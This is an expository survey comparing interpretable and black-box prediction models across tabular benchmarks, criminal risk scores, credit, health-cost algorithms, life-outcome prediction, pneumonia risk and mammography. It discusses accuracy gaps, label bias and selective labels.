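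There are other reasons not to treat the gaps in the table as the performance one must give up for interpretability. Nobody reworked the columns with an expert's help, as Rudin's team did in New York, and she expects interpretable models to gain most from that step. The leaderboard also has few interpretable methods, and none of the newer programs that search for the best small tree or rule list. The EBM's 20.6% is therefore an upper limit on the gap that interpretability makes unavoidable on these datasets, at least relative to the methods people have tried so far.

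### Choosing among interpretable models

By the same arithmetic, the EBM's error is about 17% lower than the linear model's, so replacing a linear model with an EBM reduces error by about as much as replacing the EBM with the best foundation model. The difference between the linear model and the EBM is especially large on the 13 datasets where the task is to predict a number. On those, the linear model's improvability is 38.7%, against 16.4% for the EBM, and the linear model performs worse than nearly every other model. On the 38 classification datasets, improvability is 32.1% for the linear model and 22.1% for the EBM.

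Billa and colleagues found a similar contrast among interpretable methods. On 137 datasets with a numerical outcome, EBMs and symbolic regression did best, and the linear models were near the bottom. Symbolic regression searches for a mathematical formula that fits the data. On 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, the EBM had a slight edge, but the other methods' results overlapped too much for a stable ranking. Only naive Bayes, a simple probability method, was clearly worse on most of these datasets.

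They then tried to predict which method would do best from properties of the dataset, such as its size and how closely a straight line fits it. This worked for numerical outcomes but failed for yes-or-no ones. An analyst with a classification problem therefore can't tell in advance which interpretable method will do best, so has to try several.

The study included no black-box models, so it can't show how large the accuracy gap is between them and interpretable models. It also deliberately kept the models small, for example by allowing decision trees at most six levels, and limited the time for finding good settings. An interpretable method that scored low might do better without these limits.

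### A readable rule with an opaque helper

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) presents TICL³, a method intended to combine the accuracy of a foundation model with a form people can read. It uses the foundation model TabICLv2 to build a separate linear formula for each case.

Suppose a bank wants to score an applicant. TabICLv2 first makes a prediction for each past borrower without using that borrower's own label. TICL³ fits one linear formula to those predictions and uses it for all applicants. It then uses the network's internal representation of the applicant to find the 400 most similar past borrowers. It fits a second linear formula to the first formula's errors on these borrowers, giving more weight to the closest matches. The applicant's score is the sum of the two formulas, and each column's contribution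 is its weight times the applicant's distance from the average.

Eisenberg and colleagues ran 386 tests on datasets from four benchmarks. The figures are average accuracies:

| Benchmark | Datasets | TabICLv2 | TICL³ | EBM | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 76.4% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 88.0% | 87.7% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 80.6% |
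| TALENT | 181 | 83.0% | 81.7% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 73.8% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 83.9% | 83.3% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 78.0% |

Over 386 tests, TICL³ trailed its foundation model by 1.1 percentage points. With the benchmarks weighted by their number of datasets, the EBM was about 3.5 points behind the foundation model and logistic regression was about 8.5 points behind. TICL³ beat CatBoost, a boosted ensemble, in 266 of the tests. All the methods had at most 1,600 training rows, which probably helped the foundation model, since Erickson and colleagues found that such models do best on small datasets.

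On TabArena-Lite the EBM trails TabICLv2 by 1.5 points, and wrong labels on 0.75% of the cases could in principle produce that whole difference. The ten criteria for choosing TabArena's datasets don't include checking labels against the target, and Erickson and colleagues found that earlier benchmarks used the same dataset name for versions with different targets. But label errors could explain the average gap only if they favoured TabICLv2 on many unrelated datasets.

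It is doubtful whether TICL³ counts as interpretable. Its contributions add up exactly to the applicant's score, unlike those of many post-hoc explanations. But both formulas imitate the black box's predictions, and the black box also selects the neighbours. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions don't explain how a column affected that selection. A column with a weight of zero may still have changed the result by changing which borrowers the network treated as similar.

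Their experiments suggest that much of the accuracy comes from the opaque part. On ten datasets, the shared formula alone was right 76.1% of the time, and adding the correction from the neighbours raised this to 89.9%. They also tested a faster variant that prepares a set of local formulas in advance and uses the network to blend them. For 43.8% of the real cases they examined, every weight behind the predicted class was zero, so the explanation was blank. The variant's accuracy was still within 0.3 points of the main version's on all four benchmarks.

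TICL³ fails Lipton's strictest definition of transparency because nobody could work through the network's part of the calculation by hand. It does better than a plain black box on his weaker definition, since each weight in the final formula has a meaning. A bank could tell an applicant how much income and late payments added to the score, but to explain why the formula gave income so much weight, it could only point to 400 borrowers the network had selected.

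## Predictions about people: crime, credit, health costs and life outcomes

Benchmark averages show how often simple and complex models perform about equally well, but not why. When the two tie on a particular problem, the underlying pattern may be simple enough for a short rule to capture nearly everything that can be predicted. The data may have too few cases or columns for a flexible model to find further patterns. Or the label may be poor, and the score may not count the better model's extra correct answers.

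Some tests can distinguish between these explanations. If poor data caused the tie, adding cases or columns should make the complex model more accurate than the simple one. If the label is at fault, scoring the same predictions against a better label should change the result. If neither changes the result, the problem itself is probably simple. Researchers have run only some of these tests on predictions about people, where records are often limited and labels questionable.

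### Rearrest in Florida

*Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score the risk of reoffending. After an arrest, people answer 137 questions, including whether their parents have been to jail and how many of their friends take drugs. COMPAS then gives each person a score from 1 to 10, where 5 to 7 is medium risk and 8 or more is high.

Rudin prints the rule list that CORELS found in the arrest records from Broward County, Florida:

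| Defendant | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Man aged 18 to 20 | Arrest within two years |
| Otherwise, aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences | Arrest within two years |
| Otherwise, more than three prior offences | Arrest within two years |
| Anyone else | No arrest |

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compared CORELS rule lists with COMPAS on ten test sets, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of arrest. The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. Both figures varied by almost two points from one test set to another, so neither was clearly more accurate.

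Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, needed even less information. Their logistic regression on age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS. They also paid 400 people online to read 50 short descriptions of real defendants each and say who would commit another crime within two years. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with a few changes. The Florida results look like this:

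| Comparison | Simple model | COMPAS | Lay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORELS rule lists | 66.5% | 66.0% | – |
| Dressel and Farid, seven inputs | 66.6% | 65.4% | 62% |
| Lin and colleagues, five inputs | 68% | 65% | 64% |

Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports the first two figures in the middle row. When several lay people voted on each defendant, their accuracy rose to 67%, according to lecture slides from the University of Toronto. Police rearrested 48% of the defendants in Lin and colleagues' sample, so predicting that nobody would be rearrested is right 52% of the time. Everyone in the table does slightly better than that.

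The tie with COMPAS is weaker evidence about interpretability than it looks, because COMPAS is not a complicated machine-learning model. Rudin points out that experts designed it by hand, and that its documentation suggests people could understand the formula if the company published it. COMPAS is a black box because it is secret. The comparison shows that Florida's courts gained no accuracy from that secret formula, but not whether a boosted ensemble or a neural network would have beaten the three rules. Rudin cites other studies in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predicted recidivism about equally well, across many definitions of recidivism and many types of crime.

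### What defenders of risk tools reply

Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues defend risk tools in general in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*. Several of them build and study such tools, though none has ties to the maker of COMPAS. They argue that Dressel and Farid's experiment gave its lay participants an advantage. Participants saw only facts that matter for risk, learned after every answer whether they had been right, and earned a $5 bonus for accuracy above 65%. A judge has to find those facts in a long file and seldom learns what happened afterwards. Even with these advantages, individual participants did worse than COMPAS by a statistically significant margin.

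They also object to comparing COMPAS's long questionnaire with a model that has two inputs. Many of the questions concern things a person could change, such as drug use or unemployment, and few of those answers affect the overall risk score. Probation officers use the answers to decide what help someone needs. The prediction is therefore much simpler than the length of the questionnaire suggests.

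Lin and colleagues tested the complaint about lay people on three more sets of predictions, and people did worse than the statistical tools on all of them. On rearrest for violent crime, COMPAS and a logistic regression were both right 89% of the time, while lay people were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. But police arrested only 11% of these defendants for a violent crime, so COMPAS looks no more accurate than predicting that nobody would be arrested, which is also right 89% of the time.

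Accuracy is too coarse a score here to test the claim that two or three inputs are enough. In two of the datasets, Lin and colleagues had ten more facts about each person, on subjects such as education, employment and drug use. Adding them hardly changed the accuracy of the logistic regression. Very few people had a risk above 50%, so the best yes-or-no prediction was nearly always "no", with or without the extra facts. The AUC did improve, because the model could rank people better within the low-risk majority.

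The difference would matter to an agency that can supervise only half of the people on its list. In one of those datasets, the half that the logistic regression ranked as riskiest included 80% of the people who later went back to prison. The half chosen by an existing tool, the LSI-R, included 74%, and the half chosen by lay people without feedback included 58%.

This is the strongest reply to the Florida results. It suggests that the models tied there partly because the data held few facts about each defendant, and partly because the predictions were scored as yes or no, which discards some of the detail in COMPAS's ten risk levels. But the model that made best use of the extra facts was a logistic regression with 15 inputs. The finding favours collecting more information, which a lender or court could do without using an opaque model.

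Longer questionnaires also lead to more mistakes. Rudin, in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, calculates that if staff enter 137 answers by hand and get 1% of them wrong, about 75% of questionnaires will contain at least one error. With three answers, the figure would be 3%. She gives the example of Glenn Rodriguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. If few of the answers are used in the risk score, as Holsinger and colleagues say, most of the errors won't change it. Still, researchers usually measure accuracy on checked data, so a model that relies on a long form may be less accurate in daily use.

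### Arrest is not crime

All the Florida figures measure agreement with arrest records, but the courts want to predict crime. Holsinger and colleagues quote Dressel and Farid's remark that Black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences. Unless the two groups' rates of drug offending differ by as much, arrests are a distorted measure of it.

The distortion affects the inputs as well as the label. If two people break the law equally often, the one who lives where police patrol more heavily will have more recorded prior offences and is also more likely to be arrested again. The rule "more than three prior offences" then gains accuracy by predicting where the police will be. A poor label can therefore help a short rule score well, because past and future records share the same bias. Crime itself might be harder to predict from three facts, and a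 model with more information might have a larger advantage in predicting it.

Choosing an interpretable model doesn't remove the racial disparity. In the CORELS comparison, the rule lists and COMPAS both flagged a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants as likely to be arrested, among those who were later arrested and also among those who were not.

How much we can learn about crime from the tie in accuracy between COMPAS and CORELS depends on how often the two models disagree. If they never erred on the same person, they would disagree on 67.5% of defendants, the sum of their error rates. The real figure is probably far lower, and researchers could count the disagreements without new labels. They could also compare the models on serious violence alone, where arrests depend less on police patrols, using AUC instead of accuracy.

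### Outcomes that nobody sees

Police can rearrest only people who are free, so if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns what that person would have done outside. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. An earlier decision, often made by the people the model is meant to advise, determines which cases have a known outcome.

Suppose that judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and that a black box and a rule list each predict correctly for 67% of the 700. The other 300 stay in jail, so we can't score either model on them, but we can run both and count how often they disagree. If they disagree about 60 people, one model could be right about all 60 and the other about none, so their accuracy over all 1,000 could differ by up to six points. If they agree about all 300, they are equally accurate on that group, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

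The missing outcomes can also cause the same error in both models. Imagine 200 young defendants. The judge releases the 100 whose families come to court, and police later arrest 20 of them. The judge detains the other 100, of whom 60 would have been arrested if released. The true rate for young defendants is 40%, but the recorded rate is 20%. A model with no column for family attendance will learn the lower rate, and it will appear accurate in testing because the test data also include outcomes only for defendants the judge released.

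This problem affects one of the best-known results in favour of machine learning. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 estimate by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and three co-authors that replacing judges' bail decisions with a model's could cut the number of people in pretrial detention by 40% without increasing crime. Such a model would have to release some people whom judges detained, and the records don't show how those people would have behaved if released. Differences between judges partly solve this problem. If courts assign cases more or less at random, the people a lenient judge releases include some whom a strict judge would have detained, and their outcomes are on record.

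Even if the estimate is right, it compares a model with judges, not an opaque model with a readable one. For Florida, the evidence suggests that age and past record account for much of what can be predicted from the available files, and that those files contained little information. It is unknown how much the label contributed to the tie.

### Credit: the FICO challenge

Loan repayment gives a cleaner label. FICO, the credit-scoring company, released data on about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for a line of credit, for a contest that asked for models people could understand. The data had 23 columns from credit bureaus, and the label recorded whether the borrower had fallen at least 90 days behind on payments at any time in the first two years.

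Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, describe the entry from Rudin's team at Duke. It is an additive model in two layers. The method first cuts each column into steps and learns points for each step. One column, the external risk estimate, is a summary score in which higher numbers mean a safer borrower. Its points work out as follows:

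| External risk estimate | Points towards default |
|---|---|
| Below 64 | 1.799 |
| 64 to 70 | 1.017 |
| 71 to 75 | 0.269 |
| 76 to 80 | −0.326 |
| 81 or more | −1.094 |

The method can only add points as the estimate falls past each threshold, so a better estimate never raises a borrower's predicted risk. The columns form ten groups, such as length of credit history. Within each group, the model adds up the points and converts the total into a probability of default. The second layer converts a weighted sum of the ten probabilities into a final probability. A loan officer can see which group raised an applicant's predicted risk most and which columns in that group contributed most.

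Chen and colleagues tested this model against many others on ten held-out parts of the data. They gave the rival methods the original columns and then the stepped ones:

| Model | Accuracy, original columns | Accuracy, stepped columns | AUC, stepped columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | – | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| XGBoost | 70.9% | 73.2% | 0.800 |
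| Two-layer neural network | 68.4% | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% | 0.757 |

The additive model leads XGBoost by 0.6 points, but each model's accuracy varied by about two points between test sets, so the top four can fairly be called tied. The stepped columns mattered much more than the choice between those four methods. They raised logistic regression's accuracy by 3.2 points and cut XGBoost's lead over it from 1.0 point to 0.1. Most of XGBoost's advantage over a straight-line model had come from fitting steps, which a readable model can also include.

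A defender of black boxes could still question the table. XGBoost chooses its own cut-off points, so the stepped columns gave it no new information, yet they raised its accuracy by 2.3 points. That suggests it was overfitting the original columns and that more careful tuning would have helped. The team that ran the comparison had also invented the winning method. The work came before tabular foundation models, so the tie holds only against the black boxes of the time. The small gap that Elhadri and colleagues found on credit data in 2025 was also measured against XGBoost.

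Readable models can also perform differently from one another. IBM's entry, which won first prize, consisted of six questions. Rudin gives its accuracy as 71.8%, two points below the Duke model, but its AUC as only 0.62. Some of that drop may come from how the scorers turned its answers into a ranking. About half of the borrowers defaulted, so a plain yes-or-no rule with that accuracy would have an AUC of roughly 0.71 if ties counted as half. Either way, a bank that wants to rank applicants would rank them less well with the shortest rule.

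Some of the simplicity in the credit data comes from processing done before any model was fitted. The credit bureaus had already reduced years of payments to 23 summaries, and one of these, the external risk estimate, is itself a consolidated measure of risk. That estimate may already capture some of what a black box would otherwise have to learn, which would also make the readable model less transparent than it looks. Removing the estimate and comparing the models again would show how much the result depends on it. Giving both kinds of model the raw month-by-month payments would be a harder test, and a neural network might do better there.

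The label has weaknesses, though milder ones than arrest records. A borrower who was once 90 days late and then repaid everything counts the same as one who never paid again. A bank could repeat the comparison using the money it lost as the outcome. Selective labels are probably the larger problem, because people the bank refused have no account to fall behind on. An undisclosed rule had also screened the applicants for the dataset, leaving a group in which about half defaulted. The models might not perform equally well on ordinary applicants. To find out, a lender would have to approve a small random sample of people it normally turns away, which costs money but would provide the missing labels.

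### Health costs: what a different label changes

A study of American health care shows how much the label can matter on its own. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial system that hospitals use to pick patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. Tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%.

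The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but the system predicted what each patient would cost in the following year. It predicted costs accurately, and Black and white patients with the same score had about the same costs. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

The reason is that the health system spends about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and time off work, and to Black patients' experiences with doctors. Any model that predicts costs accurately, interpretable or not, has to reproduce that difference. Leaving race out of the system's inputs didn't prevent the problem.

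They then trained three new models on the same inputs in the same way and changed only the label. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for in the test data:

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
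| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The cost model looks 36% better than the model trained on chronic conditions when both are scored on total costs, but 29% worse when they are scored on chronic conditions. The share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last. Even so, the three models' predictions are highly correlated, so a manager who looked only at the predictions might find the models hard to tell apart.

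This study didn't test an interpretable model, so it can't show whether there is a trade-off. Even if it had compared a black box with a rule list, scoring them on the cost label alone would not have shown hospitals which one found more of the sickest patients. The researchers would have needed to score both models on each column of the table.

The maker of the system had reasons for choosing costs, since the programme is partly meant to save money, insurers' records measure costs well, and a Society of Actuaries evaluation of ten leading systems used cost prediction as its test of accuracy. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it includes only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed. Black patients in the study had more illness on record but slightly fewer outpatient visits, so the count may even understate their need. Obermeyer and colleagues also checked laboratory results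 and blood pressure, and again found Black patients less healthy at the same score. A conclusion is much safer when several imperfect labels with different weaknesses support it than when only one does.

The company reproduced the finding on 3.7 million patients, among whom Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then replaced the label with a mixture of cost and health, keeping the existing inputs and training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, so the repair didn't require a simpler or more complicated model.

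### Life outcomes: 160 teams and four variables

The Fragile Families Challenge is perhaps the clearest case of complex models failing to predict much better than simple ones. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) invited researchers to predict six outcomes for children born in large American cities around 2000. The outcomes, measured at age 15, included school grades, eviction and the layoff of a parent or other main carer. The data held 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, from interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age nine. The teams could see the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers kept back the rest to score the entries.

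The score, R², compares a model's squared errors with those from predicting the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors when predicting the average)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and predicting the average gives an R² of 0. The best of the 160 entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, a model's typical error (the square root of its average squared error) is only about 11% smaller than the error from predicting the average. With an R² of 0.05, it is 2.5% smaller.

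The organisers had also fitted a linear or logistic regression with four variables that an expert had picked: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and a measure of the outcome, or something close to it, from age nine. The best entries were only somewhat better than this benchmark, and many entries did worse. For four of the outcomes, the margin could hardly have been large, because the best score was only 0.05 and any model that does better than predicting the average scores above zero.

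So this is a near-tie, but not because lives follow a simple formula. Lundberg and colleagues went back to 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. They oversampled children whose grades were far from the best model's predictions and interviewed 73 people, in most cases the young person and a parent. They divide the error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

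Irreducible error comes from variation among people who look identical in the data. Learning error comes from the gap between the model's prediction for those people and their true average. Suppose two children gave the same answers at every interview, but one later has a grade average of 2.0 and the other 3.0. The best possible prediction for both is 2.5, which is off by 0.5 each time, so the irreducible squared error is 0.25. A model that predicts 2.9 has an average squared error of 0.41, and the extra 0.16 is learning error. A better algorithm can remove the learning error, but reducing the remaining 0.25 requires different data.

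The interviews revealed several sources of irreducible error. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy early childhood, but her father died after the last interview the models could use, and she eventually dropped out of high school. Lola did better than the predicted 3.04, with 3.75. An elderly neighbour, her grandparents and an aunt had supported her, but the survey had not recorded their support. Hennessey told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. In fact, they fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out. The model predicted 2.71 and she reported 1.25.

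Stories like these are easy to find in hindsight, and a child whose grades matched the prediction may have lost a father too. The researchers partly guarded against this by not telling the main interviewer the child's grades and by including some children whose grades the model had predicted well. But interviews can't measure how much each part contributes to the error. They also didn't reveal a handful of missing questions that would have fixed the predictions for most children.

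Learning error must also be large, because the teams had outcomes for only 2,121 children. Even if an expert could cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000 and rule out any pattern involving more than two at once, the model would still have 1,000 single effects and 499,500 pairs to estimate. With so little data, the four-variable regression benefits from its small estimation error.

Defenders of complex models can therefore reasonably reply that the contest tested these models where they are weakest. Data on more families would reduce learning error, and would probably help a flexible model more than a regression with four inputs. Asking each family more questions would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, because the models would have more to estimate from the same number of children. Researchers could use the existing data to train both kinds of model on 500, 1,000 and 2,000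 children. If the complex model's lead grows steadily with sample size, small samples have been limiting its advantage. If the lead stays flat, the remaining error is more likely to be irreducible, at least with those questions.

Labels also account for some of the apparent unpredictability, though it is hard to say how much. All six outcomes are self-reported, so the grades could be checked against school transcripts. A subtler problem is that one term's grades may not reflect how well a child generally does at school. The boy called Charles reported an average of 1.75 when the model had predicted 3.15. That term he was attending an online school from the basement and often playing video games instead. His mother moved him back upstairs, and he says he got As in every later year. Lundberg and colleagues count this as an event that no model could have foreseen, but if the target is his usual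 performance, the prediction may have been about right and the label wrong. Averaging grades over several years would show that some predictions counted as errors were about right. It might not reveal much difference between the models, because their predictions were closer to one another than any were to the truth, and nearly all the teams mispredicted the same families.

Salganik and colleagues advise governments to check whether a complex model is more accurate than a simple one in their own setting, and whether any gain is worth the effort of building and understanding it. Official records cover far more people than a survey can, which should help complex models. But Lundberg and colleagues warn that the columns in such records may be less useful for prediction than answers to questions that researchers chose for the purpose. Only comparing simple and complex models on the records themselves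 could show which effect is larger, and privacy law prevents researchers from using many of these records.

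## Medicine: pneumonia risk and cancer images

Medical labels seem firmer than arrests or self-reported grades, because hospitals record which patients died and laboratories can examine tissue from a suspected tumour. But treatment changes outcomes, and doctors decide who gets treated, so even a correct record may not answer a doctor's question.

### Predicting which pneumonia patients are in danger

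In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could identify which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed and which could safely recover at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. That difference is five times the gap between the rule list and the random forest in the stroke study.

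It looks smaller next to the other models tested on the same patients. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, trained 11 models on up to 1,601 patients and tested them on 686 others. The label was a "dire outcome", meaning death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for an emergency such as respiratory failure. These are four of the models:

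| Model | AUC, 1,200 training patients | AUC, 1,601 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with extra outcomes | 0.866 | 0.863 |
| Standard neural network | 0.848 | 0.854 |
| Rule learner | 0.823 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.828 | 0.774 |

The rule learner produced 35 rules, including one that predicts no dire outcome for patients under 23 with enough oxygen in their blood. Its prediction for a patient combines all the rules that fit, giving stronger rules more weight. The learner's AUC was only 0.012 below the best network's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Logistic regression got worse when trained on more patients, and Cooper and colleagues suspect that the way they selected its variables was the cause. As in Breiman's hepatitis example, much of the apparent loss of accuracy from using a readable model came from one badly built regression.

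The best network had two advantages that had little to do with its opacity. It was trained with a method designed for ranking patients, and it also learned to predict outcomes such as the length and cost of the hospital stay, which give some indication of how ill a patient was that a yes-or-no label can't. The standard network, which had neither advantage, was only 0.003 ahead of the rules. With just 79 dire outcomes in the test set, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

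The project's other dataset covered 14,199 patients in 78 hospitals, 11% of whom died. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) measured each model's error rate as the share of patients who died among those it picked as likely to survive. When each of the eight models picked about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those patients died. The models, including a regression with only nine variables, had error rates within one percentage point of one another, whether they picked a tenth of the patients or six-tenths.

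A difference of one percentage point matters when the error rate is about 1%, though. In repeated tests at the 30% level, the neural network's error rate was 0.9%, compared with 1.5% for a method that looks up similar past patients. The 2005 study also estimated that each percentage-point cut in hospital admissions among pneumonia patients seen in American emergency departments would save $89 million a year, in 1994 dollars. These savings are a fair reason to care about small gaps in accuracy, provided that the patients kept out of hospital do equally well at home.

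### The asthma rule

A rule learner trained on one of the pneumonia datasets produced a rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have sent away some of the patients in most danger.

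The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. According to Caruana and colleagues, they knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma column or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried more about errors they hadn't found. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive care, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They judged the network too risky for patients and chose logistic regression, where they could fix the asthma problem by changing one weight.

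Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with an additive model that included some pairwise terms, the form that explainable boosting machines use. They also predicted which patients of a large hospital would be readmitted within 30 days. The AUCs were:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
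| Boosted ensemble | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The comparison includes no neural network, but Caruana and colleagues put the old network's lead over logistic regression on these patients at about 0.02, which would give the network an AUC of about 0.86. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk about this work, describes the additive model as equally accurate as the network. Much of the additive model's lead over logistic regression came from fitting its own curves. The regression used ranges that doctors had chosen for variables such as age, and the additive model's AUC fell by about 0.01 when it was restricted to the same ranges.

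The asthma error was visible in the additive model, and a doctor could delete or redraw the term. The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, which no one on the 1990s project had noticed. The curve for heart rate had a flat stretch because the database recorded both normal and missing values as zero, as it did for 91% of patients.

Using the readable model for pneumonia caused no measurable loss of accuracy and revealed faults that would have stayed hidden in the network. The readmission model is a weaker example of interpretability because it has more than 4,000 terms. A doctor can look at the few that matter most for one patient, but nobody is likely to check them all.

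Defenders of black boxes can also draw on this case. The researchers learned of the network's probable error from a readable model trained on the same kind of data. A hospital could audit an opaque model the same way, though the audit would find only errors that both models share.

### Why a correct label was not enough

Nobody disputes the deaths in the pneumonia records, but they measure each patient's risk with the treatment that patient received. A doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know the risk without hospital care. In their 1997 study, Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, but this assumption fails for patients with asthma.

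Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and that 25% would die at home. A model that predicts a 5% risk matches the records but understates the danger of sending these patients home by a factor of five. If a doctor raises the prediction to 25%, the model's AUC will probably fall, because the asthmatic patients in the test data also received intensive care, and the correction will look like a loss of accuracy.

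More records of the same kind would not help. A trial that sent patients home at random would provide the missing outcomes, but it would be unethical because some of them would be severely ill. The estimated savings are uncertain for the same reason. In the 2005 study, the network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and five of the 394 had dire outcomes. Doctors had sent 280 patients home, also with five dire outcomes. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, so nobody knows how they would have done at home.

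Interpretability doesn't provide those outcomes either. It lets someone with medical knowledge notice a suspicious curve, but they still have to decide whether the curve reflects treatment or biology. Caruana and colleagues suspect that prompt care explains the chest-pain effect, but they call for more investigation before anyone edits it. A doctor who relied on intuition alone might mistakenly edit a real effect.

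### Mirai and AsymMirai

Additive models suit tables of patient records. For mammograms (breast X-rays), most researchers start with a neural network and try to make part of it readable. In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), the philosopher Thomas Grote calls this moderate interpretability. He doubts that strong interpretability, which uses only simple models, is feasible in medicine.

Mirai is a neural network that predicts whether a woman will develop breast cancer within the next one to five years. It takes the four standard views from a screening visit, two of each breast. One network extracts features from each view, and a second, a transformer, combines them into risk estimates. In *AsymMirai* (2024), Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, including Rudin, investigated what those estimates depend on. When they gave Mirai pairs of images in which one breast was a mirror image of the other,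 it rated the risk as low every time, even when the images contained a lesion that needed attention.

That suggested that Mirai relies on differences between the two breasts, so they built a simpler model that uses nothing else:

1. It keeps Mirai's first network and extracts the same kind of features from each view.
2. It compares the features at matching places in the left and right breasts.
3. It finds the small window where they differ most, once for each of the two viewing angles.
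4. It averages the two differences to produce a single risk score.

A radiologist can see the window drawn on the mammogram and can discount the score if the window covers an implant or a spot where the breast was badly positioned. But the window shows only where the breasts differ, and the features that define the difference still come from a network that nobody can interpret.

Donnelly and colleagues tested both models on women screened at Emory University:

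| Prediction | Women | Mirai, AUC | AsymMirai, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 16,314 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Within 3 years | 8,408 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Within 5 years | 5,419 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

They understate the gap by describing the performance as similar, since all three differences are statistically significant. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so AsymMirai keeps about 85% of Mirai's advantage over guessing at one year and 76% at five. This is a real loss, and larger than most of the gaps on tabular data. However, it comes from this particular simplification, and another readable design might lose less.

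AsymMirai did much better, with a three-year AUC of 0.92, for 183 women in whom it had highlighted nearly the same spot at successive screenings. This result is promising but hard to use in comparing AsymMirai with Mirai, because the group is small, the researchers derived the cut-off for "nearly the same" from the results, and Mirai might also do better on these women.

The choice of test patients mattered as much as the choice of model. An earlier test of Mirai at Emory had included diagnostic mammograms, which doctors often order because they already suspect a problem. When Donnelly and colleagues removed them, Mirai's five-year AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.71, a drop equal to the difference between Mirai and AsymMirai. Results vary even more between countries. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports that Mirai scored 0.76 to 0.81 in American,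 Swedish and Taiwanese tests on a related measure that accounts for when cancers appear. On the same measure, it scored only 0.63 among the Mexican women in *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk*.

The labels came from pathology reports and later screenings. A woman counted as positive at five years if pathologists found cancer within that time, and as negative only if she had a clear screening at least five years later. Women who moved away or stopped attending dropped out of the test, which is one reason the five-year group is so much smaller. If they differ from the women who kept coming, neither model's AUC describes everyone who is screened.

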